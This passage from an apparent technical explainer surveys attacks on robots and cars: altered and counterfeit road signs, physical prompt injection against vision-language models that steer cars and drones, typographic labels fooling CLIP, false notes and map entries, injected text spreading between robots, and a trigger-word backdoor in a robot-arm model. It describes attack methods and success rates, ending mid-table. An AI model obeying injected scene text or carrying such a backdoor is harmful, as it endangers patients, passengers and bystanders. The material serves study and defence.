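The new measures also reverse the ranking of Zhao and colleagues' two attacks. In the white-box test, the hiding attack's frame success rate was about three times that of the appearing attack. Over a whole approach, however, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On other models, they scored 64.2% and 12.4%. Some refinements also matter little by these measures. One that Zhao and colleagues designed to make appearing attacks work over a wider range of distances raised the frame success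 rate by 22% on average when added to RP2, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

These scores are estimates from research detectors, because Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars. The formulas also treat the share of successful frames in a band as the probability of success each time the car could store a sign. If a car requires several consistent detections before it stores a sign, SysHA would underestimate the success of hiding attacks and SysAA would overestimate the success of appearing attacks.

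Memory also can't fully explain why most of the attacks failed. C1 resisted all six patterns without this kind of memory, while C2 had it and was the only car fooled. Poor transfer between models may matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues speculated that C2's stop-sign recognition was so vulnerable because its maker might have tuned it to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer models.

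The low test speed probably also helped the cars. An approach from 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had an independent 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would keep the sign hidden throughout about 0.7% of the slow approaches and 44% of the fast ones. The car-park result may therefore understate how well the same patterns could work on a road.

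Memory has a less predictable effect on attacks like McAfee's, which make a car mistake one sign for another. The attack must work from far away if the car keeps its first reading of a speed limit, but just before the car passes the sign if a later reading replaces the first. Wang and colleagues did not determine which rule commercial cars follow.

### Plain counterfeit signs

An attacker who wants a car to detect a false sign may not need to compute anything. In control runs designed for another purpose, Wang and colleagues set up ordinary stop and speed-limit signs in the car park, on a roof where no map recorded any, and the cars accepted them in all 15 runs.

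A copy of a real sign has the features that every sign detector is designed to find, so it should work on most cars that read that type of sign, whereas a computed pattern depends on transfer between models. A copy is more effective against a car that remembers signs, because one clear view can be enough. In the memory test, C2, C3 and C4 stored signs shown for only one second.

Mobileye's executives defended this behaviour in a conference call with a reporter, whose account appears in Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. They argued that the input should count as spoofing only if a person could not be expected to recognise it as an attack. The reporter objected that the camera had accepted a "street sign" that no human driver would accept.

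Each side is right about a different kind of fake. A projection on a wall looks wrong to a person, so a car with better perception could in principle reject it too. The same is true of the road signs in printed advertisements that *bAdvertisement* (2022) tested on the Mobileye 630 PRO, because a person can see that they are part of a picture. A well-made metal sign on a post would deceive a person as well, so the car would need a way to check where the sign came from rather than better perception.

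The same forged sign could be a nuisance in a car that only displays the speed limit but dangerous in one that accelerates or stops by itself.

### What maps, other sensors and drivers add

A car can use a map to find a stop sign that its camera has missed, or as a reason to doubt a sign that the map doesn't show. Mobileye's executives told Ars Technica that semi-autonomous cars could use conflicting inputs such as GPS to limit the effects of a false sign. After the McAfee test, Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quoted a company statement with a similar argument for crowd-sourced maps. But a map may not yet show genuine signs put up for roadworks, so a car cannot safely ignore every sign missing from its map.

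It is unclear how many cars on sale make such checks. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source other than the camera, though makers may leave such details out. In the car park, the lack of a map entry did not stop any of the cars from accepting a sign. But maps may have no sign data at all for a car-park roof, so the test does not show what a car would do on a road where the map gave a different limit.

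Radar and ultrasonic sensors cannot read a sign, but they can help expose a projection by detecting no solid object where the camera shows one. The Model X had both and still braked for the projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car relies on the camera when the sensors disagree. This makes sense for a pedestrian, since hitting a real one is worse than braking for a false one, but less sense for a sign that raises the speed limit, where it is more cautious not to rely on the camera. A solid fake sign would pass a radar or ultrasonic check anyway, because it has the same depth as a real one.

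A driver is a better safeguard against some fakes than others. A driver who can still read 35 on an altered sign has reason to brake when the car speeds up, as McAfee's driver did. A projected sign may disappear before the driver notices it, so the driver sees no obvious reason for the car's behaviour. A convincing counterfeit may fool the driver too, although most people would question an 85 mph limit on a residential street.

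All of these tests used cars with a person at the wheel, so their success rates do not carry over to robotaxis. Robotaxis have no driver to correct a mistake, but they may have more detailed maps and more sensors.

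## Why would a robot obey text written on a sign?

A sign classifier can output only the sign names on its list, whatever someone paints on a board. A wrong name can still cause harm, as when McAfee put tape on a speed limit sign and made a Tesla accelerate, but an attacker can't use the classifier to give the car an order that isn't on the list.

A vision-language model (VLM) can read any legible words in a picture and write a free answer. A robot needs this ability to follow a detour notice or find a ward, but it also lets anyone who can print a sign try to give the robot instructions. The danger depends on what the robot does with the VLM's answer. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a benchmark of sign-reading programs, includes several VLMs, but software matches each name they write against a fixed list of signs. This restricts a VLM's output almost as much as a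 classifier's. The danger is much greater when the VLM's answer determines the robot's next move.

### How words in a picture reach the planner

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of attacks on robots that use VLMs, write the model's output as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

I is the camera image and p is the written instruction. The vision encoder f_v turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers) that typically describe small patches of the picture. The tokenizer f_t splits the instruction into pieces of about a word each and turns them into vectors of the same kind. The language model f_l receives both lists as one sequence and writes the answer.

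For example, a picture cut into 500 patches and an instruction split into 20 pieces become a sequence of 520 vectors. The language model combines information from the picture and the instruction as it processes this sequence. Its training rewards it for using text in pictures, because many questions about documents, shop fronts and road signs can only be answered by reading that text. As a result, the patches that show the letters of "stop" affect the output much as the typed word would.

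The input sequence of a vision-language model (VLM) usually shows where the image begins and ends, so the model has some evidence that certain words came from the camera, but nothing in the sequence identifies who wrote them. A highway authority's notice and a stranger's placard are encoded as the same kind of vectors. Gong and colleagues' scheme gives the planner observations and the task as separate inputs, whereas a VLM combines them in one sequence, and only its training keeps it from treating an observation as a task.

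Some robot designers also use plain text for settings that older software stored in code. The model in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* can control either an indoor robot or a car, and an ordinary sentence at the start of its prompt specifies which. According to the report, that sentence affects whether the model draws on its knowledge of room layouts or of traffic rules. A new type of robot therefore needs only a new sentence, but the design also shows how strongly a sentence can change such a model's behaviour.

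Text in a scene can mislead a vision-language model without giving an order. In a typographic attack, a written word leads the model to give an answer that doesn't match the picture. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robot arms, cites a test of 99 models in which such attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26%.

Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, tried to make misleading text look like part of the scene. Their program gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a photograph, a question about it and the correct answer. GPT-4o then chooses a misleading word and a plausible surface for it, and an image generator draws the word into the photograph. On questions about driving scenes, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 73.4% of the time. The same measure was 47.1% with no attack, presumably because GPT-4o often answered wrongly anyway, so the text added about 26 percentage points.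 On simple object recognition, the text raised the rate only from 0.2% to 7.8%. The researchers also printed the text and photographed it in real scenes, but they present only four such cases, too few to show how often printed text works.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong command

Burbano and colleagues looked for text that would change what a robot does. Their attacker can put a printed sign or a screen in the camera's view but cannot touch the robot or interfere with its software. The attack is black-box, meaning the attacker can only send pictures to the same model and observe its outputs. It does make the generous assumption that the attacker knows the robot's task and its system prompt, the standing instructions its designers gave the model. The researchers argue that product documents often disclose such prompts and that others leak.

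The attacker knows the general scene but not the exact picture the camera will take, so the sign has to work in many pictures. The search therefore tries to

maximise over π: sum over i of 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ]

Here π stands for the sign's wording and appearance, g draws the sign into picture Iᵢ, and yᵢ is the output the attacker wants for that picture. The bracket is 1 if the model f gives that output and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of pictures in which the sign works.

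The search has two stages because there are too many combinations of wording and appearance to try them all. A second language model proposes short phrases and uses the results of each trial to propose more, until it has a short list. A statistical search then samples combinations of phrase and appearance, concentrating on those most similar to the ones that worked best.

The researchers tested three tasks:

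- In an emergency landing, a drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker wants it to choose the crowded roof.
- In the driving task, based on a research system called DriveLM, the model receives six camera views, answers a series of questions about them and outputs an action such as braking or turning. The attacker wants a different and dangerous action.
- In the tracking task, based on a drone system called CloudTrack, a detector finds cars and the model decides whether one of them is a particular police car. The attacker wants it to accept a civilian car.

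The landing and tracking pictures came from simulators, while the driving pictures showed real streets with the signs added digitally. The researchers tested the attacks on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the output the attacker wanted.

| Task and model | No sign, new pictures | Sign, pictures used in the search | Same sign, new pictures |
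|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 95.5%, for tracking, but the highest figure in its results table is 92.5%, and its conclusion gives "up to 93%". The differences are too small to change the overall result.

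The signs worked almost as well against GPT-4o in new pictures as in the ones used to design them, so they probably exploit how the model treats text in general rather than quirks of particular pictures. The evidence for InternVL2.5 is weaker. In the driving task, it gave the attacker's output for a third of the new pictures even without a sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only about 18 percentage points. The tests used little more than 100 pictures in total.

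Burbano and colleagues also adapted SceneTAP to their tasks. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 6.3% of landing trials and 77% of tracking trials, compared with 72.8% and 92% for their own attack, CHAI. SceneTAP plans its text for one picture without testing it on the target model, whereas CHAI tests many signs on the target and keeps those that work. SceneTAP is also designed to make its text look natural, which limits what it can write and where. The comparison therefore mainly measures how much trial and error helps an attacker.

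A sign designed for one picture can work better in that picture but worse in others. Optimising a separate sign for each landing picture raised the success rate against GPT-4o to 84.4%, but those signs succeeded in only 48.4% of new pictures.

To find out whether wording or appearance mattered more, the researchers weakened one at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | Weaker wording, optimised appearance | Selected wording, plain appearance | Both optimised |
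|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Driving (attacker wants the car to proceed) | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Tracking | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

Wording mattered more than appearance in all three tasks, and the ranking was the same with InternVL2.5. The gap is narrow for driving, probably because the "weaker" wording was picked at random from phrases the search had already selected. Appearance also seems to matter a great deal in the landing task, though the jump from 25.5% to 72.8% may overstate its effect. The researchers tried every phrase on the list in the plain style, while the full attack used the best one, so if 25.5% is an average over the list, part of the jump came from the choice of phrase.

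Computed patterns with no readable text succeeded much less often than the text attack, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. On a third model, LLaVA-V1.6, a pattern that covered 5.5% of the landing picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one that covered 64% succeeded 40%. The researchers also tried a white-box version of the text attack, which uses the model's internals, on InternVL2.5 and found no significant improvement. Keeping a model's internals secret may therefore protect a robot less against readable text than against stickers with computed patterns.

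### A printed sign in front of a robot car

Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and tested them on a small robotic car. They parked a second robot directly ahead of it, so the right command was to stop, and used signs designed to produce a command to proceed. They varied the lighting and the position of the parked robot.

| Condition | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
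| Sign on the parked robot | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Sign beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The percentages refer to commands that the models issued for photographs from the car's camera, not to collisions. The paper gives margins of about 18 percentage points for the two InternVL2.5 results with a sign, so the difference between 54.3% and 42.1% may be due to chance. The test without a sign had no sheet of paper in the scene either, and the researchers report no test with harmless text. A blank or irrelevant sign would have been a better control, although one seems very unlikely to raise GPT-4o's error rate from 4.3% to about 90%.

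GPT-4o also wrote an explanation of its decision. In the published example, it described the vehicle ahead, read the sign correctly, and wrote that the car could collide with walls or objects if it moved forward. It then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and gave the command to proceed. In one of the driving pictures, GPT-4o identified pedestrians and other vehicles but chose a left turn into the pedestrians' path, on the grounds that the traffic signals indicated it.

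In these examples, the model's description included the hazard, so a better camera or detector would not have prevented the error. A separate program that compared the command with the hazards in the description might have caught it. The model's explanation is weaker evidence of why it proceeded, because a model's written reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer. The paper gives examples but does not count how often GPT-4o identified a danger and then proceeded anyway.

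A person would not drive into a parked vehicle because of instructions on a sign, so the robot-car test is a clear case of visual injection. The tracking attack is more like a counterfeit, because the false marking on a civilian car might also have misled a hurried officer. A passer-by could read and report the words used in both attacks. But Burbano and colleagues also give examples in which the model's decision changed because of signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which many passers-by might not understand.

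Most of these tests score one answer for one picture, but a moving robot takes many pictures and could correct an early mistake. Burbano and colleagues therefore ran the landing task in a flight simulator as a closed loop, in which the drone's movements determine what its camera sees next. One roof was clear and the other was covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. The model gave the written claim more weight than what the picture showed. Its explanation was that the clear roof looked empty but had no explicit indication of safety.

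This is the study's best evidence that the effect can last through a whole manoeuvre. Unlike a hiding attack, a text attack may need to work only once, if the robot then sticks to its decision.

### An attacker who does not know the task

An attacker in a public place is unlikely to know what a robot's user has just asked it to do. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for this situation. The attacker knows only basic public facts about the system, such as its name, and cannot query the robot. The method generates many candidate texts and selects one that another model can read reliably in varied scenes.

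The researchers tested ten models on navigation in a simulated city and in simulated interiors. In both settings, the attack succeeded 71% to 98% of the time against eight of the models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant, and the attack succeeded against it about 30% of the time. For the physical tests, a small vehicle with a camera sent its pictures to a server, which ran the model and steered the vehicle. The attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, depending on which of six models the server used.

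An attack counted as a success if the attacker's target word appeared in the model's answer, so an answer that quoted the sign but declined to follow it would also count. This makes the results for open questions harder to interpret. It is less of a problem in the physical navigation tests, where the researchers told the model to answer with one of six short commands.

The attack depended heavily on whether the model could read the text. It succeeded 81% to 99% of the time at 1 metre from the vehicle, but only 5% to 36% of the time at 5 metres. From an angle of 60 degrees it succeeded 3% to 31% of the time, although the paper describes the attack as highly robust to changes of viewpoint. A slow hospital robot coming down a corridor would still get close enough to read such a sign. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 5 metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so a sign readable only at that range would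 probably come too late to affect a turn or a stop. Larger text would be readable from farther away.

The attack's success depended on language much more for some models than for others. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 95% of the time in English and 87% to 88% in Chinese, French and Spanish. Against the larger Llama 3.2 model, the success rate fell from 92% in English to between 12% and 18% in the other three languages.

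In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) used a stricter definition of success. They placed objects bearing text in offices, homes and suburban streets and asked models to describe the scene. Another language model then judged whether each answer followed the written instruction, adopted its false meaning, merely reported the text or ignored it. Only the first two outcomes counted as successes. In real surroundings, the attack succeeded 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 216 test pictures included copies that the researchers had blurred, darkened or otherwise altered, so there were far fewer independent scenes.

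No robot moved in this experiment, but a false description, such as "level floor" for a staircase, could cause harm if a planner relied on it.

Li and Chen also compared different kinds of text in virtual scenes. Explicit orders to disregard the original task succeeded 66.9% of the time, while text that only implied a false description succeeded 44.6% of the time. A robot that ignored written orders would therefore still be vulnerable to implied false descriptions.

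An obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore instructions in pictures. In Li and Chen's virtual scenes, this reduced the attack's success rate from 65.1% to 43.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 63.1% to 48.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three other defences, including checks of whether the object looked physically plausible, left rates between 39% and 51%. Li and Chen also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to output a code word whenever a picture contained instructions. It missed every picture with injected text and had a false alarm rate of 13.9%.

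These failures are consistent with how a VLM works, since it processes the warning and the sign in the same sequence and has no fixed rule that gives the warning priority. Instead of relying on a warning, software can remove text from the picture before the model receives it. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text gave the strongest protection of the defences they tried, but it also removed signs that a robot needs. It is difficult to distinguish those signs from text the robot should ignore. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), for example, an unprotected driving model treated an advertisement as a reason to turn right.

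An attacker may also want to delay a robot rather than redirect it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for too long. Even a correct decision could then arrive too late to be useful.

### Newer models and cars on the road

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. The newest one that Li and Chen attacked was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. In virtual scenes, attacks on it had average success rates of 57.5% to 61.5%, compared with 64.9% to 66.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attacker used a different model to plan each attack, so this small difference does not show that the newer model was safer. GPT-5 served only as the attacker's planner. These results therefore cannot show how a model released in 2026 would respond.

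Burbano and colleagues attribute their attack's higher success rates against GPT-4o on new pictures to the model's better text recognition. Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted their attack because it was worse at reading text in pictures. If they are right, improvements in reading will make robots easier to mislead unless developers also train models to give less weight to text in their surroundings. But two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend, because the models also differ in many other ways, and better models could turn out to be less vulnerable.

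The effect of false text also depends on the robot's other software. The models in these tests chose actions such as "stop" or "turn left", without the full set of programs that would carry them out in a car. An independent emergency brake could stop a car commanded to drive into a parked vehicle. It would offer less protection against a turn into a closed but empty road, because there might be no obstacle to detect. False text would be more likely to send a hospital robot built like ReasonNav to the wrong ward than to make it hit a wall, because its VLM only chooses landmarks.

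These experiments don't show whether cars now on the road use a VLM to choose their manoeuvres. Ling and colleagues write that the need for rapid responses currently keeps such models out of safety-critical control, and that driving systems use them for supporting tasks such as describing scenes. They mention this as background in a security paper and don't base it on a survey of production vehicles. Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial drone controllers let developers connect off-the-shelf models, which shows that such a design is possible but not how common it is. The risk to a particular vehicle depends on whether the model's output can change the vehicle's route or speed, and on what other software checks that output first.

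## What can false labels and captions do?

A robot may misidentify an object because of a false label, or store a false description in its record of the surroundings and act on it later. A false caption in training data teaches the model a wrong link between words and movements before the robot starts work. Removing a false label protects the next robot that passes, but a false description stays in a robot's record until new data replace it, and a wrongly trained model affects every robot that runs it.

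### A word that outweighs the object

Some robots identify objects with an image-text model, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase but cannot write an answer as a VLM can. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. According to *Not What You Asked For*, its training data consisted of 400 million pictures with captions from the web. One encoder turns a picture into a vector v, and another turns a phrase into a vector t. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions, which their cosine similarity measures:

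s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

To identify an object, the software scores the picture against a phrase for each possible name and picks the name with the highest score.

Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name of a shop, so learning to read probably helped CLIP match pictures with their captions. As a result, a photograph of an apple and a photograph of the written word "apple" can both produce vectors close to the vector for the phrase "apple". As a simplified example, suppose an apple has a note on it with the word "iPod", and the vectors for "apple" and "iPod" have length 1 and are at right angles. If the picture's vector is 0.6 times the apple vector plus 0.8 times the iPod vector, the picture scores 0.6 for "apple" and 0.8 for "iPod", so the model detects the apple but gives more weight to the written word.

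Goh, Olah and colleagues investigated this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) after Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it had learned to read. The Decoder reported that CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod, and a dog for a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. The researchers studied only one fairly small version of CLIP, so these examples do not show how common the problem was.

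Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested false labels on a much larger scale. They took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they made copies with the writing covered in the note's own colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models.

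| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (one of OpenAI's larger versions) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (a later image-text model) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP scored well below chance, choosing the written word about two-thirds of the time. Training data made a large difference. Ten copies of one network, trained on different collections of pictures, scored between 68.4% and 91.8% with the writing visible. Larger language models generally made VLMs less likely to choose the written word, although Llama 3.2 did worse than a LLaVA model less than half its size.

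Researchers have traced part of CLIP's error to a small set of attention heads in its later layers. These components pass information about text to the final picture vector. Switching off these heads reduces the errors but does not eliminate them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that an earlier method of finding the heads becomes less reliable in deeper networks.

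### Notes in a robot's workspace

GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points in this test, but a note may still change what a model does with an object it names correctly. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs overhead photographs of a real table with three baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables. Each model had to choose an object and a basket and list the steps for a robot arm. One command specified only the basket, another specified both the fruit and the basket, and the third gave a rule for sorting everything.

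The researchers wrote 20 attack texts, five in each of four categories, and used a friendly greeting as a control. They tested all 21 texts with three models, three commands and three arrangements of the table, running each combination ten times, for 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the model chose the object and basket that the attacker intended. Ranges in the results table cover the three commands.

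| Kind of text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20.0% | 0–38.0% | 0–6.0% |
| Claim of authority | 56.7–80.0% | 62.7–80.0% | 6.0–13.3% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20.0–40.0% | 22.7–46.7% | 5.3–9.3% |
| All attack texts | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The greeting never produced a wrong choice of this kind, so the content of the notes caused the errors. However, each category's result for one command comes from only 15 different photographs. The ten repeats add little information because the researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time.

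Ordinary false labels could still do harm, despite the zeros for generic labels. Every command in the test already specified the right basket or gave a rule for finding it, so the models didn't need a label. The notes were also on the table rather than on a particular basket. In contrast, a hospital robot delivering a package to the ward printed on its label depends on that label for the destination.

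One of the texts that claimed authority gave no order. It only said that the correct basket was out of use, which was a false description like those Li and Chen tested. It succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-4o, 82% against Gemini and 3% against Qwen3-VL.

Notes with new sorting rules worked only when the command already contained a rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to replace. If so, a more detailed command can make a robot easier to mislead, but the study tested only one command with a rule.

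The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, so the models had read the text and treated it as a reason to act, as GPT-4o did in the robot-car test. The paper attributes Qwen3-VL's resistance mainly to its paying less attention to text, and warns that a more prominent note might work better. But when attacks failed, Qwen3-VL mentioned the note and rejected it 20.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for GPT-4o, so inattention probably isn't the whole explanation. The study measured errors in plans the models made from still photographs, and did not test whether a robot arm would then make the wrong delivery.

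### Copied codes and markers

Barcodes and QR codes avoid the confusion between a word and an object, because ordinary software decodes them by fixed rules. A barcode often contains only a number, and a database records what the number stands for. In the common 13-digit retail barcode, the last digit is a check digit. The scanner multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds the results, and checks that the total is a multiple of 10, which catches any single misread digit. A QR code contains extra data that lets the scanner rebuild damaged parts.

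These features protect against dirt and scratches, but not against copying. A copied barcode has the right check digit because all its digits match the original's. The scanner reads it correctly, and the error comes from assuming that the code is on the object it was made for. If someone swapped the barcodes on two bins in a pharmacy like the one in Beijing, a robot that relied only on them would fetch the wrong medicine.

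Position markers fail in a similar way. Such a marker is usually a black-and-white square with a pattern that encodes a number. The robot looks up that marker's place on its map, measures its own position relative to the marker with its camera, and combines the two:

robot's position = marker's position on the map + robot's position relative to the marker

For example, the map may place a marker 40 metres along a corridor. A robot that sees the marker 2 metres ahead calculates that it is at 38 metres. If the marker is actually a copy placed at 10 metres, the robot is at 8 metres, and its estimate is wrong by 30 metres even though the camera measured the distance correctly. A robot that also counts its wheel turns could detect that it cannot have travelled that far.

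A QR code can also contain a sentence. If software passes that sentence to a language model, the code creates the same problem as instructions written on a wall, except that people nearby cannot read it.

### A false entry in the robot's map

A robot that remembers where objects are does not have to search for them each time, but it can also remember a mistake. *Not What You Asked For* tested this in simulated homes, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. A detector found the objects, and CLIP compared each with the name in the request. The robot stored the result in a three-dimensional map of 5-centimetre cubes. The attack was a printed label with the requested object's name, placed in the home along with the real object.

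The robot picked up something other than the requested object in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). It relied on the stored entry every time and did not check again before grasping. In several trials, it recorded the label early, explored for several seconds and then returned to the stored position.

The 59 trials were the only ones, out of 1,199, in which, without an attack, the robot could find the right object and carry it to its destination. Using only these trials makes it easier to attribute the errors to the label, but their small number also shows how unreliable the robot was. Written words do not affect the robot's original detector. The researchers added CLIP and let it overrule the detector, because other robots use similar models. In a separate test, they also fooled one of those robots, which can only navigate.

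In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot "picked up" the label itself, and in the other three it took a knife that stood in front of the label. The robot could pick up a label because the simulator attaches a nearby object to the gripper without modelling physical contact. A real gripper might not be able to lift a flat sticker. The study clearly shows how a map can preserve an error, but it is weak evidence of how often a real robot would deliver the wrong thing.

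The paper suggests that robots check an object from several angles before recording it, or look again just before grasping it. A second look might only repeat the mistake, because the label was still in view when the robot picked up the object. Measuring something that does not depend on reading, such as the object's shape, would probably be a better check.

### False reports that spread between robots

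Robots can also share a record, so one false report can affect them all. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied this in a simulated kitchen where the language model GPT-4o-mini planned for up to three robots. They inserted the attacker's text directly into a robot's list of observations instead of showing it to a camera. A real robot would first have to notice the text and read it correctly, so the researchers describe their success rates as an upper bound.

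The main attack used text meant to make the robots break two objects while putting food in a fridge. In tests with one robot and five runs for each kind of text, a plain order in the observations led the robot to break 20% of the objects. The share rose to 70% when the text presented the same order as a response to a false safety problem. The false description seems to have made the order more persuasive, but the samples were very small.

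Another text falsely said the fridge was faulty and told the robot to put the food elsewhere. Without an attack, the robot had moved 77% of the food on average. With the false text, it put no food in the fridge in any of the five runs, although it seldom carried out the new instruction either. A false report can stop a robot's work even if the robot doesn't do what the attacker wants instead.

In a test with two robots, the researchers inserted text only into the first robot's observations. The second robot took at least one harmful action in all five runs, and in three of five when they repeated the test. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first robot. The researchers attribute this to the model choosing the first robot's action before it encountered the second robot's text. That cannot be right as stated, because both robots' observations were in one prompt, and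 a language model processes the whole prompt before it starts its answer. The order of the text may still have influenced which robot the model chose for the harmful action.

When the researchers sent the model a separate request for each robot's action, the second robot took no harmful action in five runs. Five runs are too few to show that the problem was gone, since a true rate of 45% would still produce no harmful actions in five runs about 5% of the time. The robots also still shared a memory. A text designed to exploit this put false claims into the second robot's memory in all five runs and led it to take a harmful action in one.

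The robots completed both their own task and the attacker's in 13 of the 30 attack runs with more than one robot. A hospital that checked only whether each delivery arrived would miss this kind of attack.

### False captions in training data

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from recordings of robot movements, each paired with a written instruction. An instruction that does not match the movements is a false caption, and the model can learn the mismatch. Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested this in *!Imperio, smolVLA* on a real robot arm whose task was to put a toy brick on a black square.

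The researchers trained the model smolVLA on 320 genuine recordings, then added one or three poisoned ones. In each poisoned recording, the instruction began with a trigger word, "!Imperio", and a single fixed arm position replaced all the genuine movements. They tested each model 30 times with ordinary instructions and 90 times with the trigger word. A test counted as a success if the arm placed the brick on the square within 30 seconds.

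| Poisoned recordings added | Success, ordinary instruction | Success, with trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Three poisoned recordings, less than 1% of the training set, were enough to make the robot arm fail every time it received the trigger word. It moved to a fixed position instead of doing its task. The word worked at the beginning, middle or end of an instruction, although the recordings had it only at the beginning. Someone who tested the robot with ordinary instructions would have noticed nothing, because its success rate on these stayed at about 50%.

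The strange word alone reduced the unpoisoned model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%, so poisoning accounts only for the further fall from 27.8% to zero. The result for a single poisoned recording is less certain. The arm still moved roughly as it should but missed the target, and the researchers trained only one model with each number of poisoned recordings, so some of the difference could come from chance variation in training.

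An attacker would need to contribute recordings and also get the trigger word into an instruction. Contributing recordings may be fairly easy where people share robot data openly. Bühler and Schutera cite a community collection of 22,900 recordings, 1% of which would be about 230. They did not test a collection of that size, and they note that poisoning language models has taken a nearly constant number of samples rather than a constant share of the data. It is unknown whether the same is true of robot models.

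### A swapped label on the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital pharmacy packs two medicines. Package 1041 weighs 120 grams and is for Ward 4, while package 1042 weighs 310 grams and is for Ward 7. Someone swaps the two labels before the robot arrives. The pharmacist orders the robot to take package 1041 to Ward 4, and the robot picks up the package labelled 1041, which now contains the medicine for Ward 7.

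| Record | What it contains after the swap | Does it expose the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's order | 1041 to Ward 4 | No |
| Robot's scan | 1041, with a valid check digit | No |
| Delivery log | 1041 arrived at Ward 4 | No |
| Pharmacy's packing record | 1041 weighed 120 grams, but the robot now measures 310 | Yes |
| Patient's prescription | A different medicine from the one in the package | Yes, if a nurse checks the contents |

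The first three records agree because they all depend on the number on the label, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. The packing record reveals it because someone weighed the package before the swap and stored the weight separately from the label. This check would fail if the two packages weighed the same.

Other changes to the label would show up in different records. If someone copied label 1041 instead of swapping it, the scan log might show the same number in two places at once. If someone changed the printed ward but left the barcode alone, the printed ward would no longer match the pharmacist's order. If someone added text that sent the robot to another ward, the records would show a change of destination without an authorised order.

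The nurse's check is the last before the patient receives the medicine, and it works only if she examines the medicine itself, because the outside label will match the prescription.

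## What can a cloned voice make a robot do?

A cloned voice is a synthetic copy of a person's voice, which an attacker can use to say things that person never said. Cloning helps the attacker only if the robot, or someone who controls it, obeys orders because of whose voice they are in. A visitor can send a hospital robot to the wrong ward in his own voice if it takes orders from anyone, but he has to sound like the pharmacist if it takes orders only from her. Even with her voice, he can make the robot do only what she could order it to do.

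### The path of a spoken order

A spoken order goes through four or five steps before the robot moves.

| Step | What it does | What a stranger needs to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Records sound | To be within range |
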